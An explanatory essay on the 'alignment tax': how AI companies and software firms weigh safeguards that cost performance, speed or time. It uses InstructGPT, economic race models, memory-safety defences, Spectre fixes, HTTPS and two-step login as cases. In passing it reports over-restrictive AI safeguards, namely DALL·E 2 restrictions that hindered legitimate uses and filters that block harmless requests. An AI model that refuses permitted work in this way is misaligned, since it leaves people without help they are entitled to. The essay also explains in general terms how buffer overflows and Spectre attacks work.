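# When firms adopt AI safety techniques that cost performance, speed or time

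## What safety costs and how adoption can be measured

Companies that build artificial intelligence can reduce the harm their systems do by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, checking its answers with a second system, having a person watch while it works, or holding it back for more testing. Most of these safeguards require more computing or staff time, make the product less useful, or delay its launch. Two groups of companies decide whether to accept these drawbacks. Providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models and sell access to them. Deployers are the businesses that use those models in their own work and products.

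The time, money and performance that one early safeguard required are fairly well documented. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that staff had trained further on human judgements of good and bad answers, so that it would follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, described what this took in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The process lasted about nine months, and Leike roughly guessed that it cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The first version also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI mostly fixed this by mixing some of the original training text back in.

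In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI's decision to ship InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence that companies will sacrifice performance, speed or time for safety, because the same training made the product easier to sell. The harder cases are safeguards that give paying customers little or no benefit.

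### The alignment tax

Researchers call the extra cost of a safer system, compared with an otherwise equal one, an alignment tax or safety tax. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try to do what people want. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The tax for real safeguards falls somewhere between these extremes.

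Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in San Francisco by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's circle had been thinking mainly about development time. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a proposition readers could vote on, claimed that a hurried but careful project would take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, than one "cutting all possible corners" with the same ideas and similar computers. A project needed only a better than 25% chance of success to count as careful.

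In his talk, Christiano treated the tax as something technical research could lower. He posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that one branch of the policy work in them aimed to make people better able to bear whatever tax remained. Whether companies do bear it is largely an empirical question, and in 2019 there was little evidence.

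Leike split the tax into three kinds. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned version. A *development tax* is the money and effort spent on alignment work: researchers, computing, and payments to the people who rate answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a trained model into one fit to release. Leike thought the development tax for InstructGPT would have been much the same for a model ten times larger, so it is proportionally smaller for big projects. Delay also shrinks with practice, and by the time of the post OpenAI could do in three months what had once taken nine. Leike warned against extrapolating from this, since more capable models would at some point need new methods.

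To put a price on lost performance, Leike proposed asking how much extra computing the safer model needs to get back to the old standard. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the computing, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which forgets that those tasks would have needed one attempt anyway.)

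Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. The tolerable tax could be far higher elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to do the safety research for its next model, and that this research would cost 1% of the new model's budget without the tax. A 1,000% tax would raise the share to 11%, which is a lot of money but perhaps bearable, because the laboratory isn't selling the research to customers who could switch to a cheaper supplier.

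Once a model is on sale, the tax takes more specific forms. *Inference overhead* is the extra computing needed to run the model with the safeguard. It was 23.7% for an early set of Anthropic's classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that judge whether a request or response is harmful, and 20% in one case of monitoring AI agents. *Latency* is the time a user waits for a response. A *false positive* is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or flags, which burdens someone who did nothing wrong. Some safeguards remove a capability altogether, and others reduce privacy. For example, a provider that wants to search past conversations for misuse has to keep them, which conflicts with zero data retention, a contract term that requires it to discard prompts and responses after processing them. Delay also loses the firm sales, and possibly a lead over rivals.

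The drawbacks of a safety technique cannot be reduced to a single number. A bank might accept 20% more computing but refuse outright to let a supplier store its prompts.

### Stages of adoption

Companies often announce a safeguard well before it protects anyone, and sometimes they never put it in place. The table lists five stages of adoption and shows roughly who bears the burden and who benefits at each.

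| Stage | What has happened | Who mostly pays | Who mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A company describes the method or promises to use it | The company's research budget | The company's reputation, and rivals who copy the method |
| Tested | It runs the safeguard in an experiment or on a little real traffic | The company and the users in the trial | The company, which learns the cost |
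| Optional | Customers may switch it on | Customers who do | Those customers and the people they serve |
| On by default | It runs unless a customer opts out | Nearly all customers, and the provider's computing budget | Customers, and outsiders whom misuse would have hurt |
| Mandatory | Customers, or companies, have no choice | Every customer, or every competitor | Outsiders above all |

Adoption, meaning actual use in normal operation, starts only at the optional stage, and for some risks an optional safeguard gives little protection. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting shoppers can sensibly be optional, because the shop wants it on. But an optional filter against questions about making weapons is nearly useless, because the customer it is meant to stop will leave it off.

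Most of what companies say about safety concerns the earlier stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, and they differ in which risks they cover and what would trigger action. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. Several companies did deploy additional safeguards with models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

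A safeguard can be mandatory because a provider imposes it on all its customers or because the law requires it. A provider can drop its own requirement next month, and its customers can leave for a competitor. A law binds the competitors too, which changes the economics a good deal, because Leike's worry about a 10% tax was about being 10% more expensive than someone else.

The market tends to fail in the table's last column. Bengio and colleagues explain that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so the cost of making a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Their example is a system that generates sexual images of someone without consent, where the victim is neither the seller nor the buyer. Legal liability could make companies bear that cost, but it is unclear how well existing law can do this when a harm is hard to trace to one design choice and developers, application builders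 and users share responsibility. A company that delays a release for more tests may also lose customers to a less cautious one.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Very few companies train the most capable models, so ten cases may reflect the decisions of only three or four management teams. Those teams also watch one another closely and hire one another's staff, so it would be a mistake to treat the cases as independent.

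The companies also supply most of the figures. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep private much of what they know about training problems and internal test results, while patchy incident reporting makes it hard to tell how consistently companies apply the safeguards they describe. The likely bias depends on which decision a company is defending. A company that has just adopted a safeguard has reason to report a small overhead, while one that has just dropped a safeguard has reason to report a large one. Costs are also easier to count than benefits, because extra computing appears on an invoice, whereas an attack that a filter prevented usually goes unrecorded.

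Causes are also hard to separate when several act at once. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike offered this as an example of a company losing a market because of a safety tax, but conceded that the products differed in several other ways. Similarly, when a company adds a safeguard shortly after a lawsuit, a scandal and a new law, it is hard to tell which of them led to the change.

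The most serious gap in the evidence is probably that companies rarely report the safeguards they reject. A team that tries a method, finds that it halves the product's speed and gives up has little reason to tell anyone. The safeguards with known losses in performance, speed or time are mostly those that companies kept, so their drawbacks are likely to be smaller than those of the typical candidate. Looking only at these safeguards makes companies seem more willing to accept such losses than they are. Cases where a company withdraws or weakens a safeguard already in use are therefore valuable, because they give outsiders rare evidence of a loss the company would not accept.

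### Two predictions from economics

Because the evidence is so thin, it helps to know in advance what to expect. Two economic models lead to rather different predictions, largely because their assumptions about the cost of an extra unit of safety differ.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing firms. The firms could be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency bears the loss. The provider and the agencies can both reduce such errors by paying for more safety training data. The provider first decides how much data to collect, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides whether to add its own data before the agencies compete for customers.

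An agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost that would remain with unlimited data, b is the penalty for having only the minimum (n = 1), and β governs how quickly more data shrinks the penalty. Take some invented numbers: a = $10, b = $4 and β = 1. The unit cost is $14 at n = 1, $12 at n = 2, $11 at n = 4 and $10.50 at n = 8. Each doubling of the data halves what is left of the penalty, so the savings dwindle while the data costs as much as ever. If one unit of data costs an agency $4, and each extra dollar of unit cost takes $100 off its profit, the agency should stop at n = 10, with a unit cost of $10.40.

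Competition raises this stopping point above what the agencies would choose as a group. An agency with lower costs takes business from the others, so its gain is mostly their loss. By Tsoy's formulas, if eight agencies offer moderately similar services (a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each has about 3.3 times as much to gain from cutting its costs as the group does. In the example, a cartel would stop at about 5.5 units of data instead of 10.

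Total safety spending can fall as more rivals enter the market, because each agency then sells less and gains less from spending on safety.

The provider's data helps every agency at once, but the provider cannot collect the full value. Suppose its data fits each agency's needs less well than the agency's own, so that 4 units from the provider count as 2 and 16 count as 4. At $4 a unit, going from 4 to 16 costs the provider $48. Each of the eight agencies can then buy two fewer units of its own, which saves them $64 in total, so the industry as a whole gains $16. But if bargaining over a flat subscription fee gives the provider half of the savings, it receives only $32 for its $48 and stays at 4 units. The agencies would be better off jointly paying the $16 difference, but none of them offers to because each bargains separately.

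In this example the chatbots end up equally safe either way, since each agency tops its data up to 10, but the industry wastes money because eight firms buy separately what one supplier could have bought once. Safety becomes vulnerable when the provider has so many customers that they add nothing to what it supplies.

We would therefore expect deployers to pay fairly readily for protection against errors that embarrass them, and providers to be slower to make general improvements whose value goes to customers. Having several providers instead of one should lower fees but leave safety spending about the same. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider should also change only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability can raise safety spending, but it can also reduce it by making the whole business less profitable.

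Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. The other major assumption is that extra safety investment never makes the product less useful. In the model, firms have already chosen their preferred balance between safety and usefulness, the cost of which is included in the term a, and more data only brings the chatbot closer to that balance. This seems reasonable for errors such as bad advice about bookings, but it excludes most of the disputed safeguards, because the complaint about those is that they made the product worse.

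*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the trade-off between safety and performance as a race between developers for a prize. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance. A disaster destroys the prize and imposes a loss on every developer, including those who were careful. The important quantity is θ (theta), the steepness of the safety tax. It is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same. If θ is zero, better performance doesn't reduce safety, and if θ is negative, better performance increases it. The paper gives self-driving cars as a product for which the tax might be small or absent, because few people would buy a fast but dangerous one.

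The effect of extra computing on safety depends on θ. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing spent on them, and two identical developers each have an 80% chance of not causing a disaster. The chance that neither does is 64%. If both double their computing for safety and for performance, that chance rises to about 68% when θ = 0.5 but falls to about 55% when θ = 2. In this example, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous when θ is above 1.

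The effect of closer competition also depends on the size of the tax. When the tax is high, developers of nearly equal ability have the strongest reason to cut corners, since giving up a little safety noticeably improves their odds of winning. Helping the laggard catch up then increases the risk, while a clear leader has room to be careful. When the tax is low, close rivals can both stay safe, but a widening gap tempts the developer who has fallen behind to cut corners. This second result assumes that any developer can cause the disaster. If only the winner can, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard for every positive value of θ.

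Jensen and colleagues could not prove these claims in general, so they solved the race by computer for many combinations of settings and checked that the pattern held. The results are best read as regularities within one model. They also assume that developers value performance only as a way to win. If a better product earned a company more money whether or not it was ahead, the company would have less reason to relax once in the lead.

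Newer work reaches broadly similar conclusions, with some complications. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as familiar that competition leads firms to underinvest in safety, and tries to measure the size of the effect. It discusses a paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry puts more of its fixed resources into speed when it is split among more firms. It also discusses a paper by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low and won't race if it is high, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when each can hide how capable its systems are.

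## Memory protection and processor fixes that slow computers

Before Leike guessed that a 10% tax might be prohibitive, software security researchers had often quoted 10% as the largest slowdown that a protection could cause and still be widely used. The evidence is also better in software security than in AI. Academics published many protections along with their overheads, whether or not any company adopted them, so the protections that companies used can be compared with those they passed over.

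### How a memory error becomes an attack

A running program stores its data in numbered memory cells and finds it with pointers, which are stored cell numbers. In C and C++, the languages behind most browsers and operating systems, the programmer must make sure that each pointer leads to the right place. Suppose a program sets aside 16 cells for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types. If someone types 24 characters, the last eight overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This is called a buffer overflow, and it is a spatial error, meaning that the program reads or writes outside the area it was supposed to use. In a temporal error, the program gives up some memory but keeps using the old pointer to it, although the cells may now hold something else.

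An attacker can use such a mistake to take control of the program. The memory near the user's name may hold a return address, the location of the instruction the program should go back to when it finishes its current task. An attacker who picks the extra characters carefully can replace that address and make the program jump to instructions of the attacker's choice. Other attacks change a single piece of data, such as the cell that records whether the user is an administrator, or make the program read too far and reveal passwords.

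### The 10% rule of thumb

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues asked in their 2013 survey, *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, why most of the proposed defences against these attacks remained unused. The table shows ten of the defences they compared. Slowdown is the extra running time on a standard set of demanding test programs, given first as an average and then for the worst case.

| Defence | What it does | Slowdown (average / worst) | In general use in 2013 | Compatibility problem |
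|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page permissions | Stop a program from rewriting its code or running data as code | 0% / 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code as they run |
| Stack cookies | Place a secret value beside each return address and check that it is intact | 0% / 5% | Yes | None |
| Address randomisation | Puts code and data at unpredictable locations | 0% / 0% | Yes | Needs movable code |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of return addresses | 5% / 12% | No | Some error handling |
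| Write integrity testing | Limits which data each pointer can change | 10% / 25% | No | Existing libraries |
| Address randomisation including the main program (32-bit machines) | Leaves no code at a fixed location | 10% / 26% | No | Needs movable code |
| Data space randomisation | Encrypts data in memory | 15% / 30% | No | Existing libraries |
| Control-flow integrity | Allows jumps only to approved places | 16% / 45% | No | Existing libraries |
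| Baggy bounds checking | Checks that pointers stay inside their area | 60% / 127% | No | None |
| SoftBound with CETS | Catches all spatial and temporal errors | 116% / 300% | No | Existing libraries |

The survey says cautiously that defences that slow programs by more than "roughly 10% do not tend to gain wide adoption in production environments", and adds that some people put the limit at 5%. Szekeres and colleagues didn't estimate a threshold statistically, and their figures give no particular support to 10%. Every defence in general use had an average slowdown of about zero, while every defence that averaged 5% or more went unused. No defence fell in between, so the limit could as easily be 1% or 4%. They also relied on slowdowns reported by the tools' developers for different programs on different machines, and called the numbers rough estimates. The 10% limit is therefore an expert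 judgement, and if anything the figures suggest a lower one.

Address randomisation provides the best evidence that speed mattered. It hides the location that an attacker needs the program to jump to. The organisations behind most versions of Linux randomised the addresses of shared libraries, which had almost no effect on speed. But they left the main program at a fixed address, even though this gave attackers a way round the defence, because making it movable slowed programs on 32-bit machines by 10% on average.

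Most of the other unused defences also had compatibility problems. Programs depend on libraries of ready-made code that someone else has compiled. Many defences keep records about each pointer or piece of data, and a library built without the defence doesn't update those records. This can set off a false alarm that stops a working program. In the full survey, seven of the ten unused defences conflicted with existing libraries. These included nearly all the slow ones, so a simple comparison of adopted and unused defences can't separate the effect of speed from that of compatibility.

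Szekeres and colleagues blamed compatibility for the failure of write integrity testing and control-flow integrity, whose overheads they thought "can be considered low". In a shorter article a year later, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) described their judgement of overheads as subjective and treated only a doubling of running time as unacceptable. By that standard, a control-flow defence that slowed programs by 10–45% was acceptable, and problems with libraries kept it out of use.

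*GPT Conjecture* (2019), a paper on control-flow integrity by other researchers, nevertheless turns the rule into a definition. It repeats the sentence about 10% almost word for word, then defines a defence as having "acceptable performance" if it adds less than 10% to running time and less than 100% to each kind of memory use.

Even companies that rejected memory-safety tools because of the slowdown may have misjudged the tradeoff. In *Memory Safe C/C++*, the computer scientist John Regehr lists several possible reasons why companies left these tools unused. The slowdown might do more harm than the attacks. But companies might also overrate that harm because they feel it immediately, whereas security failures come later. The tools might crash or raise false alarms, or people might be used to unsafe software. If short-sightedness or habit is the main reason, companies' low tolerance for slowdowns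 is weak evidence of how much the protection was worth.

### Spectre, Meltdown and Chrome's site isolation

In January 2018 Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit the processor itself. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can detect those traces by timing later reads, and use them to work out data that the attacking program isn't allowed to read. There was no simple bug to correct, and guessing ahead makes processors so much faster that nobody wanted to give it up.

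Meltdown could expose the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, to ordinary programs. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the widely used fix, which removes the kernel's memory from the map that each program uses to find its data. The processor then has to change maps whenever a program calls on the operating system, so a database that constantly reads and writes files slows down more than a program that mostly does arithmetic. Linux turns the fix on by default on affected processors, since any program could otherwise attempt the attack. Administrators can turn it off, which makes most sense on machines that run only trusted code.

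Some fixes for Spectre were too slow for general use. One, speculative load hardening, prevents the processor from exposing data loaded on a wrong guess. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 account of new protections for the iPhone, states that consumer operating systems still had no solution to one variant of Spectre because general fixes of this kind had a "prohibitive CPU cost".

Browsers were especially exposed because they routinely run code from untrusted websites. Code from a malicious page could use Spectre to read passwords or messages belonging to another site open in the same process (a running program with its own separate memory). Browser makers first made the clocks available to web pages less precise, in some cases rounding to a thousandth of a second, which made the timing attack harder. They also disabled a feature for sharing memory, which disrupted legitimate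 web applications such as the design program AutoCAD. They then changed how browsers translate web code into processor instructions, so that the processor's wrong guesses would reveal less. This slowed some work by up to 15%, and Chrome's engineers found they couldn't keep up with new variants of the attack and eventually judged the approach impractical.

Google chose a different solution for Chrome, site isolation, which runs each website in its own process so that an attacker can reach little worth stealing. Reis (2018) announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that it was on for 99% of desktop users. Google left it off for the other 1% to measure and improve performance. Companies could turn it on for their staff a few versions earlier, so it went from optional to default within months.

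Google began work on site isolation long before Spectre, to defend against attackers who break into the part of the browser that displays pages. The work took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or altered code. Spectre made it more urgent, but Google could respond in 2018 largely because the software was nearly ready.

Reis and colleagues compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without site isolation. Site isolation raised total memory use by 9–13%. Web pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content, but they took noticeably longer to reappear after users pressed the back button. At the fast end of the range, that wait rose 28%, from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

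The slowdown and memory use would have been greater without a good deal of engineering. Chrome lets tabs showing the same site share a process, and keeps a spare process ready for the next page. Without the spare, first content would have appeared up to 5.1% later, or 41% later when users pressed the back button. The overhead looked much worse in tests of single web pages than in ordinary use. One page with ten processes needed 89% more memory, but users with several tabs open benefited from sharing processes.

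The team again had to compromise for compatibility. They drew the boundary around whole sites, because a stricter one could have caused problems on up to 13.4% of page loads. They also had to stop one site from fetching another's private data while still letting it load shared scripts and images. If Chrome had relied only on the labels that websites put on their files, it would have blocked 20% of responses. The team reduced this to less than 1% by having Chrome check the files' contents as well.

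Reis and colleagues explain that the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because the attacks were severe and the other fixes had serious drawbacks. With site isolation on, Chrome could drop the changes that had slowed web code by up to 15% and restore the precise clocks. Google was therefore replacing one drawback with another, which is easier than adding one where none existed. This case isn't a clear exception to the 10% rule, because the rule concerns running time and, according to the 2013 survey, memory use was much less of a problem for most programs. At the time of Reis and colleagues' 2019 paper, Google had not yet deployed site isolation on phones, where memory was scarcer.

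In the six months before Google launched site isolation, it received nine reports of bugs that let one site read another's data. It received two in the six months after, and site isolation contained both on desktop computers. The counts are small, but the team also found 94 bugs of this type from 2014 to 2018 that the design would have blocked, except for some kinds of data it doesn't cover.

### Cheaper protection since 2022

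Bounds checks, which slowed programs by 60% or more in the 2013 survey, have since returned in a form that slows them much less. C++ programmers often keep data in containers from the language's standard library, such as lists that can grow. A hardened version of the library checks each access to these containers and stops the program if the access is outside the container's bounds. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), the company introduced the hardened library in Chrome in 2022 and then made it the default on the servers behind Search, Gmail and YouTube. The average slowdown was 0.30%.

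The slowdown is small partly because the hardened library checks only its own containers. Code that handles pointers directly can still go out of bounds, and most temporal errors need other defences. Compilers can also now remove many checks that they can prove unnecessary, and Google's engineers found and removed a redundant one, which cut the slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. They left out the checks in a handful of places where speed was critical, after reviewing each one. The remaining slowdown still takes up many machines, because Google does so much computing.

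In return, the checks found more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. They also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers. Crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30%. As with InstructGPT, the safeguard also improved the product in a way the company would have wanted anyway.

Google's engineers put more work into compatibility than the 0.30% figure might suggest. They first switched the library on in tests and fixed hundreds of bugs it exposed. They then gave developers time to adapt to it in pre-production systems before introducing it to live services over several months. Very few components remained exempt. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes the rollout and Google's work with Apple on the library.

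The low overhead then became an argument for wider use. Dargo (2026) explains in *C++26* that the three main versions of the C++ standard library already had hardened modes, but each worked differently. The 2026 edition of C++ standardises them, and the proposal for this change cited Google's results.

A more thorough remedy is to write new code in a language that prevents most memory errors. Rust does this mainly through rules that the compiler enforces before the program runs, which avoids much of the slowdown from checking memory while it runs. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google used Rust for new work and left most of the old C and C++ in place. By 2025 its Android developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

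Adopting a new language mostly takes development time, and in this case the safer language eventually became the faster one to develop in. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than comparable C++ changes, and engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Rust might not explain all of the difference, because engineers may pick different kinds of task for each language. Vander Stoep suspects that growing experience with Rust explains much of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024, but gives no figure for the cost of training engineers.

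Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has more than 1,000 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code. This figure is less certain because it rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. The C and C++ code had roughly 1,000 flaws per million lines. Even if nine more flaws had gone undetected in the Rust code, its rate would still be about 500 times lower.

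Apple reduced the slowdown by building the checks into the processor. Its Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025, marks each small piece of memory with a secret tag. The processor allows access only through a pointer with the same tag. A buffer overflow reaches a neighbouring piece with a different tag, so the app crashes before the attacker gains anything. The system also changes the tag when it reuses memory, which catches many errors in which a program uses memory it has already freed.

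The chip designer Arm published the underlying method in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. One mode reported errors after a delay, which gave attackers a brief opening. Apple insisted on immediate checks, although these demanded much more of the hardware, and spent five years making them fast enough. It dedicated processor area, speed and memory to the feature. It also reduced the number of checks by using tags to protect the smaller pieces of memory and leaving the larger ones to software that already kept different types of data apart. Apple's engineers then estimated how many tag checks the operating system would need and designed the chip to handle them.

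Apple calls the effect on performance minimal but gives no overall percentage. It gives more detail on security. Its attack specialists took sequences of exploits that real spyware had used against iPhones and tried to adapt them to the new system, substituting other bugs where necessary. They could not get any of the sequences to work again. Apple was testing its own product, but real attacks are a more demanding test than a count of bugs found.

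Google had offered an earlier version of memory tagging on Android only to people who joined its programme for high-risk users. Apple turned its version on for everyone with the new phones. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, and developers of outside apps can choose whether to use it. Apple says the spyware it mainly aims to stop targets very few people. Nearly all buyers therefore bear the overhead of a protection they will never need, but the work to reduce that overhead means few are likely to notice it.

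## Website encryption, two-step login and supplier attestations

Website encryption was also very slow at first but came to need very little processing. Most browsing was still unencrypted five years after Google showed this, largely because website owners had to buy, install and renew certificates. Two-step login and the security forms that the US government collected from software suppliers never slowed computers much, but people objected to the inconvenience and paperwork.

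### Encrypting the web

Browsers and websites communicate using a protocol called HTTP, which sends data unencrypted. Anyone on the route between them, such as the operator of a café's wifi, can read or alter that data. HTTPS, which Netscape introduced in the 1990s, encrypts it. When a connection opens, the site presents a certificate to confirm its identity, and the two computers agree on a secret key. This exchange, called the handshake, requires extra messages and some heavy computation.

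HTTPS got a bad reputation because encryption required so much computation. In an early benchmark, Apostolopoulos, Peris and colleagues found that encryption could slow web servers by "a couple of orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundredfold. Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach (2002) measured a smaller slowdown in *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*. With encryption on, their servers handled less than a third as many requests per second, and in the worst case about a ninth. To simulate a busy online shop, they bought two books from Amazon and replayed the same pattern of requests. At the time, Amazon encrypted only its payment and delivery pages. Other companies bought special hardware to handle the encryption.

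Google offered HTTPS as an option in Gmail in 2008, but not as the default, because it could slow mail down. In January 2010 Google turned it on for everyone, though users who cared more about speed could still switch it off. *Default https access for Gmail* (Schillace, 2010) attributed the change to months of research on the tradeoff between security and delay. *Google Gmail Switches HTTPS to Always On by Default* (Prince, 2010) noted that it also followed calls from security experts and news of attempts to get into the accounts of Chinese human rights activists.

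That summer, a Google engineer reported in ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010) that encryption took up less than 1% of the processor load on Gmail's user-facing servers and that Google had needed no additional machines. Coarfa and colleagues had pushed their servers to the limit handing out ready-made files, so encryption was most of the work, while Gmail's servers probably did much more for each request. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't mean that encryption itself had come to need hundreds of times less processing. The handshake still delayed users because it needed two extra round trips between browser and server, though Google was changing Chrome to need only one.

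The extra processing was therefore no longer a good reason to avoid HTTPS, but in 2015 only about 30–45% of page loads in Chrome used it. Certificates were a more persistent obstacle. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, report that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and had to repeat the work when it expired. They let about 20% of certificates lapse, after which visitors could see a browser warning.

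Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates were free, and software could request, install and renew them automatically. Another company, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, so a price of zero was not enough to bring about wide adoption. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depended on each other. Automation kept the cost of each certificate low enough to give it away, and because there were no payments to arrange, hosting companies could switch on HTTPS for millions of customers at once. Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and spent only about $3 million in 2018.

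Small websites seem to have gained the most. Aertsen, Korczyński and Moura (2016) found in *No domain left behind* that Let's Encrypt was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017. About 60% of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. Among these less popular sites, 81% of those using Cloudflare supported it, compared with 24% of those using GoDaddy. Cloudflare turned HTTPS on automatically for free, while GoDaddy charged extra for it on most plans. This doesn't prove that price and convenience caused the gap, because different hosts attract different customers. OVH also made HTTPS free and automatic, but only 49% of its less popular sites supported it.

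### Which change raised adoption?

Let's Encrypt's contribution to the spread of HTTPS looks large if we count websites but much smaller if we count visits. By early 2019, about 35% of the top million sites with HTTPS used its certificates. But these were mostly small sites, and its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by people using a test version of Firefox. The share of page loads using HTTPS roughly doubled in the four years after Let's Encrypt opened, and most of that increase must have come from large sites that could easily afford certificates.

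Large sites had several reasons to switch to HTTPS at about the same time. The 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency had made encryption a public issue, and Google had begun to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that the number of top sites using HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017. HTTPS's share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016 alone.

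Browser warnings came too late to start this rise. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about typing passwords and card numbers into unencrypted pages, and Chrome didn't label all HTTP pages "not secure" until 2018. But warnings may have kept the rise going, and site owners could respond to the general label before it appeared because Google had announced it nearly two years earlier. Between the announcement and the label, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, the protected share of Chrome traffic on Android grew from 42% to 76%, and the number of top 100 sites using HTTPS by default grew from 37 to 83.

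The US government provides the clearest example of a single measure's effect. The White House ordered federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS. *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), by 18F, a technology team inside the government, found that the share of the executive branch's .gov domains supporting HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority after the order. The government overtook the private sector, which faced most of the same prices and browser changes but was under no such order.

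By about 2020 HTTPS accounted for 95–99% of page loads in Chrome, and growth then largely stopped. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as home routers and company intranets, for which certificates are still hard to get. Many of the remaining public HTTP sites could have switched without much difficulty, but their owners hadn't paid attention to the problem.

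Google then made the warning much harder to ignore. The old label appeared only after the browser had connected, when an attacker could already have interfered. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Google had offered this as an option since 2022 and tried it on a small share of users before making it the default. In the trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Google could make this the default in 2026 because nearly every site already used HTTPS, whereas in 2015 the warnings would have interrupted people constantly.

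### Two-step login

Two-step login requires something besides a password, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Google's *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) reported that a text-message code blocked all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt on the user's phone blocked more of the phishing and targeted attacks.

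Few people turned on two-step login when it was optional. A Google engineer said in 2018 that less than 10% of active Google accounts used it, and Twitter reported 2.3% of its active accounts for the second half of 2020. In 2021 Google enrolled more than 150 million people automatically and reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. That is well short of the near-total protection in the 2019 figures, probably because Google already required extra proof from anyone whose login looked suspicious.

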